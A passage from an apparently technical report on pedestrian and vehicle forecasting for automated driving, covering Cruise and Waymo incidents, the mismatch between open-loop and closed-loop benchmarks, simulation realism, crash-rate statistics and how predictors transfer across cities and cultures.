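A rule to slow down whenever a car hits a person in the next lane would have made the Cruise vehicle brake gently and stop short of the pedestrian. This would not have required predicting her path after the Nissan hit her, and Cruise's staff were probably right that no forecast could have done that. The argument for slowing before the Nissan hit her is weaker, because people often wait between lanes without being hit, but the vehicle could at least have stopped accelerating.

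The system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. It had failed to recognise what the vehicle had hit, and predicting her movements would not have corrected that error.

### NHTSA's unfinished inquiry into Cruise

On 16 October 2023 NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2023) cites two crashes with injuries and two public videos of vehicles encroaching on pedestrians. The agency wanted to know whether the vehicles' driving policies were a cause.

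NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise in January 2025 without determining whether the company's vehicles had been cautious enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), Cruise had identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, including five collisions, three of which caused injury. In all five, the vehicle took avoiding action but could not prevent the collision. That does not show that it had been cautious enough, since a vehicle that approaches too fast may also brake as hard as it can at the end. Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles changed only what they did after a collision. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed the case, so there were no vehicles left on the road to correct.

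### Stopping for a school bus

Traffic law sometimes removes the need to estimate whether someone is hidden. When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers covered by the law must stop and wait until the signals end, even if they see no children. An automated vehicle can obey this rule without predicting whether a child will appear, but it must recognise the signals and keep waiting.

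Waymo's vehicles have driven past stopped school buses. Waymo's December 2025 recall report mentions features designed to keep its vehicles from impeding priority vehicles. These features apparently led some vehicles to classify themselves as blocking a school bus and needing to move on. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

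*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours. By late January, Austin had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall.

NHTSA's November 2026 query into whether the recall worked covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because a vehicle can pass a bus without getting a citation, and school buses run much less during the summer holidays.

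## Forecast accuracy and driving safety

Wrong forecasts contributed to several of the crashes described above, but a forecaster that scores better on accuracy may not make a vehicle safer. Researchers usually measure accuracy by displacement error, the distance between forecast and recorded positions. This measure counts a metre of error the same wherever it occurs, even though only some errors change what the planner does.

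### When the larger error is harmless

Suppose an automated vehicle 2 metres wide is driving down the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. Car A is approaching on the far side of a median, in a lane the vehicle will never enter. Car B, in the next lane, is about to drift 0.9 metres over the line. A forecasting model places A 2 metres too far along its lane. It places B 1 metre too far from the vehicle, which would keep B 0.1 metres inside its own lane. The planner therefore calculates 0.85 metres of clearance and keeps the vehicle on course, and the vehicle collides with B.

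Two other forecasters make different errors in the same scene:

| Forecaster | Error for car A | Error for car B | Average error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | Collision |
| Second | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.75 m | Collision |
| Third | 3.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.75 m | The planner expects 0.35 m of clearance and slows down |

The second forecaster halves the average error but does not prevent the collision. Only the third prevents it, although its average error is the largest. The direction of an error also matters. If the first forecaster had put B 1 metre too far over the line instead, its displacement error would be the same, but the vehicle would have braked harder than necessary.

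### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

One remedy is to weight each error by how much it affects the ego vehicle's plan:

weighted error = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the error for road user *i*, and *w*ᵢ is how much a metre of error for that road user would change the cost of the plan. With a weight of 0 for car A and 1 for car B, the three forecasters score 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 metres, so the third is now the best.

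*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) argues that such a metric should distinguish harmless errors from catastrophic ones without depending on a particular planner. These aims are hard to combine, because whether an error is harmless depends on what the planner does. A planner that always moves away from a car in the next lane might have avoided B even with the first forecast.

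Weighting also leaves a larger problem unsolved, because recorded traffic does not react to the forecasts being scored. Scoring against recordings is called open-loop evaluation, whether or not the errors are weighted. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives, in simulation or on the road, and its actions change what happens next.

### Eight forecasters in a simulator

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how well open-loop accuracy predicts driving performance. They used ten forecasters, ranging from a constant-velocity model to large neural networks, and trained the learning-based ones on about 60,000 scenarios from SUMMIT, a simulator with real street maps and dense traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. They then connected eight forecasters to a planner in the same simulator. The other two were too slow to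 run.

The experiments used two planners, which controlled only the vehicle's speed. RVO takes one forecast at each step and picks a speed that avoids collisions with road users at their forecast positions. DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. Each experiment tested each forecaster in 50 scenarios. The driving score weighted safety, average speed and smoothness equally, so safety made up only a third of it. Because the vehicle rarely hit anything when DESPOT controlled its speed, the safety measure counted the time spent within 1 metre of another road user.

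Displacement error on recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, forecasters with larger errors even tended to drive better. Tran and colleagues then changed how they measured accuracy and recorded how far each change moved the correlation in the expected direction:

| Change in measuring accuracy | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure it while the forecaster is driving, in reacting traffic | 0.77 | 1.16 |
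| Count the best of several forecast paths | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Count only road users who may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Include road users with missing observations | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Total gap to explain | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Traffic that reacts to the automated vehicle made the largest difference. Different forecasts make the vehicle drive differently, other road users respond, and the forecasting model then has to predict situations that are not in the recordings. Scoring only the relevant road users, a crude form of planning-aware weighting, helped much less.

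Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the gap to reacting traffic with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. The effects overlap, and for RVO they add up to more than the total, so these shares are not a true breakdown. The total appears to be the distance from a perfect correlation of −1. If so, the correlations measured in reacting traffic were about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. With eight forecasters, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the evidence is convincing only for RVO. Cause may also run the other way, since smooth driving may make nearby people easier to predict.

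### Accuracy that arrives too late

Computing time also affected the driving score. DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, so a slow forecaster leaves it less time to compare plans. Tran and colleagues ran the simulator in real time and then slowed it down, to give the planner ten and thirty times as long:

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Ten times as long | Thirty times as long |
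|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (transformer) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the planner drove best with constant-velocity prediction, out of the eight methods tested. When it had thirty times as long to compute, the recurrent network gave slightly better results than constant velocity, and the transformer's were nearly as good as constant velocity's. Faster hardware than the team had in 2023 would reduce the networks' disadvantage in speed, but a planner can always use spare computing time to examine more plans, so the trade-off between accuracy and speed would remain. This trade-off does not affect RVO, which needs only one forecast per step.

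### A rule-based planner against learned ones

A similar mismatch appears when researchers score the ego vehicle's planned path instead of its forecasts for other road users. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in nuPlan, the simulator used for BIBeR above. nuPlan builds 15-second scenarios from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and keeping to the road.

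Their rule-based baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of a lane and sets its acceleration by

d*v*/d*t* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap it wants to keep. The constants *a* and δ set how briskly it accelerates. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches *v*₀. When the gap shrinks to *s*\*, the last term cancels the 1 and the car starts to slow.

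Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It forecasts everyone else at constant velocity, generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds and drives the one that scores best. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
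|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |

The closed-loop ranking is almost the reverse of the open-loop ranking. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score, although it receives only the lane's centreline and the vehicle's own recent movement, with no information about other road users. In closed loop, its small errors build up until it leaves the road. IDM can score badly in open loop just by choosing a different lane from the human driver, even if both lanes are safe.

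Without forecasting, PDM-Closed's closed-loop score fell from 92 to 86, but a constant-velocity forecast was enough for it to beat every learned planner in the comparison. That may reflect the design of nuPlan as much as the value of forecasting. The simulator gives planners everyone's exact position and speed, and PDM-Closed picks its path with a formula that closely resembles the one used to score it. It also never changes lanes, which is when a planner most needs to know whether another driver will make room. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scored only 80 in reacting traffic, so a score of 92 hardly shows that PDM-Closed drives better than a person.

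The simulated traffic is unrealistic in both versions of the test. In one, the other cars replay recorded driving, so they don't react to the ego vehicle and seem aggressive. In the other, they react according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Dauner and colleagues consider unrealistically passive.

### Planning with the cameras switched off

On another dataset, nuScenes, a planner could score well in open loop without any view of the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on only the vehicle's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". Its planned positions were off by an average of 0.35 metres over three seconds. VAD and UniAD, two much larger models that also use cameras, were off by 0.37 and 0.46 metres. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images,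 its planned paths were barely worse.

Even a rule that drove straight on at the current speed was off by only 0.83 metres, less than UniAD (1.03) and VAD (1.25) when neither received the vehicle's speed and acceleration. About 74% of the dataset is straight driving, for which this rule is usually right. But the usual scores did not count how often a path hit the edge of the road. The rule's paths did so in 8.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the small network and 1.6% for the full version of UniAD.

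### Short simulations from real recordings

NAVSIM, a benchmark introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024), is a compromise between the two kinds of evaluation. A planner receives real camera and lidar data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the vehicle along that path while everyone else moves as recorded. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

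NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, and DAC is 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area. Either failure makes the whole score 0, however close the vehicle's path was to the human driver's. TTC depends on the time to collision, EP on progress and C on comfort. A vehicle that waits for a pedestrian and makes half the possible progress, with full marks otherwise, scores (5 + 2.5 + 2) / 12, or 0.79.

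The benchmark also leaves out scenes that are too easy. Driving at constant velocity scores 79% in the full dataset but about 21% in the selected test scenes. A network that uses only the vehicle's own motion, like the one by Li and colleagues, reaches 66%, while good camera-based planners reach 84%.

Replayed traffic can still produce wrong scores. Suppose a recorded pedestrian crossed because the human driver stopped for her. A planned path that keeps going hits her in the simulation, although on the street she might have seen the vehicle coming and waited. If she instead waited because the driver kept going, a path that slows down for her loses points for progress, and she stays put in the simulation even though she would have crossed on the street. NAVSIM also doesn't count most collisions in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind, so it would be a poor test for the needless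 braking that led to Cruise's and Zoox's recalls.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which also tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Before the test, software renders camera views from about a dozen positions around where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner plans another four seconds from each position, and the positions closest to the end of its first path count most. Across 83 planners, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test.

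On the benchmark's hard scenes in March 2026, the constant-velocity planner scored 11, the network without sensors scored 14, and DrivoR, the best planner that uses cameras, scored 55. PDM-Closed was still slightly ahead with 57, but it receives the true positions of everything around it. Even DrivoR's collision score fell from 99 at the recorded starting points to 92 at the rendered ones, where the planner starts slightly out of place.

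In this version, other vehicles react by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but pedestrians walk exactly as they did in the recording. It therefore cannot test whether a planner anticipates how a pedestrian will respond to the vehicle. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

### How far the benchmarks agree

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results from NAVSIM's first version and from Bench2Drive, a fully closed-loop test on 220 simulated routes. The two tests' rankings of eight planners agreed closely (correlation 0.90). Displacement error correlated only weakly with Bench2Drive results across seven planners (−0.36), and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

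SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth of eight in Bench2Drive. Progress scores predicted the Bench2Drive ranking better (a correlation of 0.83) than collision scores did (0.45). However, the collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, which made it hard to tell the planners apart.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because they also say that the scoring rules used for these eight results report slow driving separately and relax the time limit. Closed-loop scores also depend on which errors the benchmark's designers chose to count. Under the older rules, for example, each slow-driving penalty multiplies the score by 0.7 and a collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. A vehicle that finished its route with two slow-driving penalties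 would score 0.49, just below the 0.5 for one that hit a pedestrian but made no other mistake.

Engineers can use open-loop error to check whether a larger version of the same model is improving, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models of different kinds. Wang and colleagues cite research by a Waymo team which found that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as the models and their training data grew. This relationship did not hold between different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends testing both on real recordings and in a simulation that reacts to the vehicle's actions.

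### Scoring the realism of simulated road users

An aggressive planner will look safe in a closed-loop test if the simulated people always give way. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which researchers try to simulate road users realistically. It defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, including both careful and careless driving.

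Each entry simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds, 32 times per scene. The score depends on how likely the real recording would be if the 32 simulations accurately represented what could happen. If a recorded car was moving at 8 metres per second at a given moment, and 8 of the 32 simulations had it close to that speed, the likelihood is about 25%. The benchmark does this for nine measures in three groups: movement, such as speed and acceleration; interaction, such as collisions and distance to the nearest object; and position on the map. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, giving collisions more weight than most measures, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

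*Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports that the 2023 winner scored 0.517. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test for SUMO, a conventional rule-based traffic simulator. Because the test versions differ, these scores do not show that SUMO is better than the 2023 winner.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows that simulated drivers can be more realistic but less competent. Drivers that learned by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.68 for realism, and 0.725 when training also kept them close to a small amount of human data. SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, scored highest at 0.755 but collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. A planner tested among SMART's drivers could therefore be in collisions that the simulated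 drivers caused.

The benchmark leaves out several things that matter for predicting intentions. Simulated road users have only a position and a heading, so they cannot look at the vehicle, wave or signal a turn. The benchmark also scores each measure separately, so a simulated driver could have realistic speeds and gaps but yield on the wrong occasions. Most importantly, a recording shows only how people responded to what the recorded vehicle did, so the score cannot measure how realistically simulated road users respond when the vehicle does something else.

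Newer simulators can produce more realistic camera images. HUGSIM, for example, reconstructs streets from photographs and renders new views as the ego vehicle moves, while surrounding vehicles react to it. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses HUGSIM to test planners trained elsewhere. The surrounding vehicles' reactions can still be unrealistic, even when the images are realistic. A planner trained in simulation can also overfit to the behaviour of the vehicles it trained with, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports this tendency in its learned driver.

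### What crash rates can and cannot show

Crash rates on real roads are better evidence of the whole vehicle's safety than any benchmark score, because other road users react to the vehicle and crashes are the outcome that matters. Waymo publishes its crashes per mile by severity and type, alongside estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates, and reports considerably fewer injury crashes than those estimates.

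The result depends on which drivers the vehicle is compared with. An average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a vehicle can beat it and still do worse than a careful driver. The miles also have to be similar, because crashes are more frequent on busy city streets than on freeways, and a robotaxi company chooses where and in what weather it operates. Police records miss many minor crashes, while a robotaxi's sensors record almost every contact. Comparing only crashes that cause injury reduces this difference in reporting but leaves fewer crashes to count. There are too few deaths for a useful comparison. People in the United States die in traffic at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so the expected number at that rate is only two or three deaths even over 200 million driverless miles.

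Even a perfect comparison would not isolate prediction. The rate of crashes caused by a wrong forecast is roughly

(risky encounters per mile) × (share forecast wrongly) × (share of those that end in a crash)

Suppose someone steps out in front of a vehicle once every 10,000 miles, the vehicle fails to predict it 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures end in a crash. The vehicle would then crash once every 10 million miles. A second fleet that fails twice as often, but drives slowly enough to halve the share of failures that end in a crash, would have the same crash rate. Better sensors, easier streets and other drivers who swerve in time can also keep the crash rate low when predictions are poor.

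A company could separate these effects by assigning two forecasters at random to otherwise identical vehicles. If the vehicles crash once every 10 million miles, however, the company would need about 1,500 crashes, or 15 billion miles, for each forecaster to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in the crash rate. Detecting a halving of the crash rate would still take about 500 million miles for each. Hard braking and near misses are more common, so comparing them would take far less driving, but the company would have to show that they predict crashes. It could also check its logs after each crash or near miss and count how often the forecast had been wrong, which crash rates per mile don't show.

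## Prediction in other cities and cultures

Developers usually collect most of their data in a few cities, because operating in each new one is expensive. *Shifts* (2021), which presents driving data from the Russian company Yandex, notes that fleets therefore often face distribution shift when they start operating elsewhere. The rules, vehicles and habits in a new city may differ from those in the city where the forecaster was trained.

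### Four things that change

Road layout and traffic rules are the most visible differences between places. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand regional driving, describes what drivers should do when a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing without lights. In Britain, they should slow down before she steps out. In the United States, they should yield if she intends to cross and stop once she enters the crossing. A prediction model that had learned only the American pattern might predict too late that a British driver will brake.

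The mix of road users changes too. The Chinese version of the same scenario adds an electric bicycle. A forecaster trained on data with few electric bicycles may predict that one will move like an ordinary bicycle and underestimate its speed.

People may also behave differently in the same situation, for example by accepting a shorter gap between cars. Finally, the recordings differ, for example in resolution. A pedestrian 30 metres away might be 100 pixels tall in one camera's images and 200 pixels tall in images from a camera with twice the resolution. A model trained on the first camera's images would estimate her distance in the second camera's images as 15 metres.

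These differences need different remedies. New layouts and road users mainly change P(*o*), the frequency of each kind of observation, and more varied data from almost anywhere can help with that. Different behaviour changes P(path | *o*), what people do next after the same observation. A model trained on data from elsewhere will then learn the wrong predictions, however much data there is, unless its input also includes some indication of its location. Engineers can often correct for differences in recording by converting all the data to the same units and format.

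### Red lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya

For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (2017), Pelé, Bellut and colleagues filmed pedestrians at three signalled crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. In Strasbourg, 41.9% of 3,814 crossings were against a red light, compared with 2.1% of 1,631 in Nagoya. Among people who reached the kerb during a red light, 76.3% in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya crossed before it changed.

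Neither road width nor the speed limit explains such a large gap. People crossed on red less often where there were more lanes, but only one Nagoya site had six lanes, and the other three had no more than two. The speed limit was 50 km/h at every site. However, the study covers only one city in each country, and differences in traffic volume or the length of the red phase could account for part of the gap. Pelé and colleagues suggest repeating the study at other sites in both countries.

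The correction for prior odds used earlier for JAAD shows how this could affect a predictor. The odds that someone who arrives on red will cross on red are 3.2 in Strasbourg and 0.06 in Nagoya, a ratio of about 53. If a predictor trained in Nagoya gives a person a 10% chance of crossing, the corrected figure for Strasbourg is 86%. The corrected figure exaggerates the danger to an approaching vehicle, because many people who cross on red do so when no car is near. But a planner that relied on the 10% would be wrong about most of the people at red lights in Strasbourg.

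### Gaps in an identical street

Virtual reality removes differences in layout and recording. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, analysed data from 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who physically walked across the same virtual street. The cars drove at 30 km/h with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. These are the results for people crossing alone, without a zebra crossing, except that the waiting times may include trials with virtual companions:

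| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Median accepted gap | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| A quarter of accepted gaps were no longer than | 4.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Median waiting time | 9.5 s | 12.7 s |

The Japanese participants were more cautious, but the difference was far smaller than the one at red lights. This may be because countries differ more in how people treat rules than in how they judge moving cars. The comparison is only suggestive, since one study covered France and the other Germany, and participants in a virtual street were in no physical danger.

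Pedestrians also varied a great deal within each country, so knowing the country still leaves much uncertainty about what a particular pedestrian will do. Even when a neural network was trained and tested on data from the same country, its predictions of the accepted gap were off by more than a second on average.

When virtual pedestrians crossed first in a risky 4-second gap, the median gap that participants accepted fell to 5.5 seconds in Germany but stayed at 6.5 in Japan. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) reports a similar contrast between Spanish and Australian participants facing an automated vehicle. The Australians waited for a clear sign that the vehicle would stop and said that daring pedestrians had not influenced them. The paper presents this as evidence that people of Asian origin are more cautious than people of European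 origin, but a comparison of Spain with Australia is weak evidence for that.

### Jaywalking laws

Laws on crossing outside a crosswalk or against a signal vary by place, and several American jurisdictions have relaxed theirs. Since January 2023, California's Freedom to Walk Act has barred police from stopping a pedestrian for jaywalking unless a collision is an immediate danger. New York City passed a law in 2024 that lets people cross outside crosswalks and against the signal, but they must still yield to traffic with the right of way. Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking.

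These laws don't necessarily describe what people do. Crossing on red was illegal in Strasbourg too, but most people who arrived on red crossed anyway. Uber's design in Tempe, which did not account for jaywalking, would have been a mistake under any law. A change in the law can still make old recordings misleading if people change their habits, so a developer would have to compare recordings from before and after the change.

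### Crossing predictors on another dataset

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven predictors on one of two datasets, PIE or JAAD, and tested them on the other. All did considerably worse than on the dataset they were trained on, and some did worse than random guesses weighted by the share of pedestrians who crossed. The researchers did not give the predictors the car's speed, so reliance on the recorded driver's braking as a direct input cannot explain the drop.

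They also averaged the outputs of three copies of each predictor, one trained on PIE, one on the whole of JAAD and one on the part with behaviour labels. For I3D, a network that processes video, the results were:

| Test set | AUC, trained on the same data | AUC, average of three | Calibration error, same data | Calibration error, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
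| JAAD, whole | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| JAAD, behaviour labels | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The averages understate the problem of moving to a new place, because in every test at least one of the three copies of the model had trained on the dataset being tested. The extra training data even helped on the small dataset with behaviour labels.

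Correcting a model's probabilities on one dataset did not work well on others. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to fit held-out examples, gave the lowest calibration error, 0.042 on average, when training and test data matched. The error doubled to 0.085 with the three-way average. A planner that slows at a calibrated 1% risk in one city may therefore need new calibration data in another.

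Pedestrians' intentions are harder to predict in traffic with few signals and little yielding, even for a model trained on such traffic. For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) recorded about 5,000 pedestrians in a dense Indian city. People there often hesitate, pause or change direction after starting to cross, and drivers seldom yield, even at crosswalks. PCPA's AUC was 0.71 on this data, compared with 0.79 on JAAD and 0.86 on PIE. MaskPCPA, which matched or beat PCPA on both older datasets, fell to 0.61.

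Bokkasam and colleagues appear to have trained the models on each dataset separately. If so, the scores show how hard the Indian data is, and a predictor trained in Toronto might do even worse on it. The lack of signals was probably not the main difficulty, since PCPA scored 0.72 at places without signals or crosswalks and 0.66 at places with them. Darkness mattered more, with an AUC of 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night.

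Researchers still mostly test crossing predictors on the same datasets they used to train them. For example, the main scores of *TrajFusionNet+* come from training separately on PIE and JAAD. A further comparison uses both datasets together, but neither approach tests predictions in an unfamiliar place.

### Path forecasters on another dataset

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted several driving datasets to a common format, with the same length of history and the same spacing of map points. This removes some of the differences in recording. They then trained forecasters on one dataset and tested them on the others. The table gives the minFDE in metres for vehicles six seconds ahead, using MTR, the forecaster that won Waymo's competition in 2022:

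| Trained on | Recorded paths | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.33 | 3.89 | 6.72 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.10 | 1.68 | 4.04 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 2.52 | 3.14 | 1.78 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.78 |

Each column compares forecasters on the same scenes, so the difficulty of the test set does not affect the comparison. On Waymo's data, the forecaster trained on nuScenes had almost four times the error of the one trained on Waymo's data. On nuScenes, the forecaster trained on Waymo's data had only 8% more error than the one trained on nuScenes, probably because the Waymo data is larger and more varied.

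Pedestrian forecasts transferred better than vehicle forecasts. When AutoBot, a smaller model, was trained on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo's data, its error on Waymo's pedestrians rose by 37%, from 1.28 to 1.75 metres, while its error on vehicles more than doubled. Most pedestrians keep walking in a straight line in any city, but a car's path depends heavily on the layout of lanes and junctions.

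Feng and colleagues also compared three cities within one dataset, nuPlan, with 10,000 samples from each. The measure here is minFDE plus a penalty of up to 1 for giving the best path a low probability:

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained in Singapore had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues attribute to driving on the left. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained in Boston did worse in Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, than in Singapore. Mirroring the Singapore recordings would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the side of the road.

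The Shifts researchers trained prediction models on data from Moscow in dry weather and tested them in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including in rain and snow. For one group of five models, the minFDE after five seconds rose from 1.64 to 2.28 metres. The researchers did not train a model on the new cities for comparison, so some of the increase may reflect harder scenes or the weather.

### Driving on the other side of the road

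There is conflicting evidence from simulated drivers on whether a model can cope with a change in which side of the road traffic uses. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* gives an example in which a driving model trained in Singapore keeps left in Boston, where traffic keeps right. One of the model's four cars meets another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none reaches its goal. After the model is adapted, all four keep right and arrive safely.

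*TerraZero* (2026) reports that simulated drivers trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for drivers whose training included Singapore. The drivers learned by trial and error in simulation and were rewarded for progress along the road, which encouraged them to follow whatever lane direction the map gave. A model that learns from recordings may instead learn a fixed habit, such as keeping left. The result suggests that training in simulation can carry over to new road layouts and traffic rules, but it doesn't show whether the same training could teach a model how readily pedestrians in Singapore step into the road.

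### More varied data

In the UniTraj experiment, combining all three datasets cut MTR's error on nuScenes from 2.33 to 1.81 metres. Variety mattered as well as quantity. When Feng and colleagues limited each dataset to 30,000 samples, training on Waymo's data, which contained about twice the share of turns, still gave the best average across the three test sets.

The benefit was uneven. On nuScenes, the penalised error for right U-turns fell from 8.1 to 3.0, but for stationary vehicles it rose slightly. In the hardest group of scenes, where the actual path differed most from a simple extrapolation of past movement, the error fell only from 4.25 to 4.20. These scenes include the sudden changes that a vehicle most needs to forecast well. The combined training data included nuScenes itself, so the experiment does not show how well a model trained on broad data would perform in a city absent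 from that data.

Synthetic data has helped less with forecasting. Training AutoBot on 30,000 generated traffic scenes before training it on nuScenes left its error almost unchanged, at 3.56 compared with 3.55 without the generated scenes. *CityGen* (2026) reports consistent gains in perception and planning from generated images that imitate the appearance of a new city, but these images do not by themselves change how the people in them move.

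### Local training and its side effects

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local data. When Feng and colleagues took an AutoBot model trained on Argoverse 2 and fine-tuned it on Waymo's data, its penalised error fell by 2.06 on Waymo's data but rose by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. Engineers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. A company can avoid it by mixing old data into the new training, or by keeping a separate model for each city, which means testing and maintaining all of them.

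A forecaster can also adapt while the vehicle drives. A few seconds after each forecast, the tracker has recorded where everyone went, which provides a correct answer to learn from without human labelling. According to *T4P* (2024), some earlier methods of this kind greatly improved forecasts on unfamiliar datasets, but they adjusted only the last layer of the network because the answers arrive late and in small numbers. Most of the answers come from ordinary walking and driving, so a vehicle could adapt well to local lanes within minutes and still have seen nobody run into the road. Its software would also be changing after the company had tested it.

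### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

If the system could recognise unfamiliar scenes, it could slow down or ask a remote operator for help. Shifts tested whether a forecasting model's uncertainty could distinguish the new cities and weather from Moscow in dry weather. On the final test set the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. Shifts suggests that this is because forecasts are uncertain everywhere. A driver in Moscow who may turn either way can produce as much uncertainty as an unfamiliar street in Tel Aviv.

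Another approach is to watch the forecast errors over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies quickest change detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of measurements starts to behave differently. A simple version keeps a running total:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *k*)

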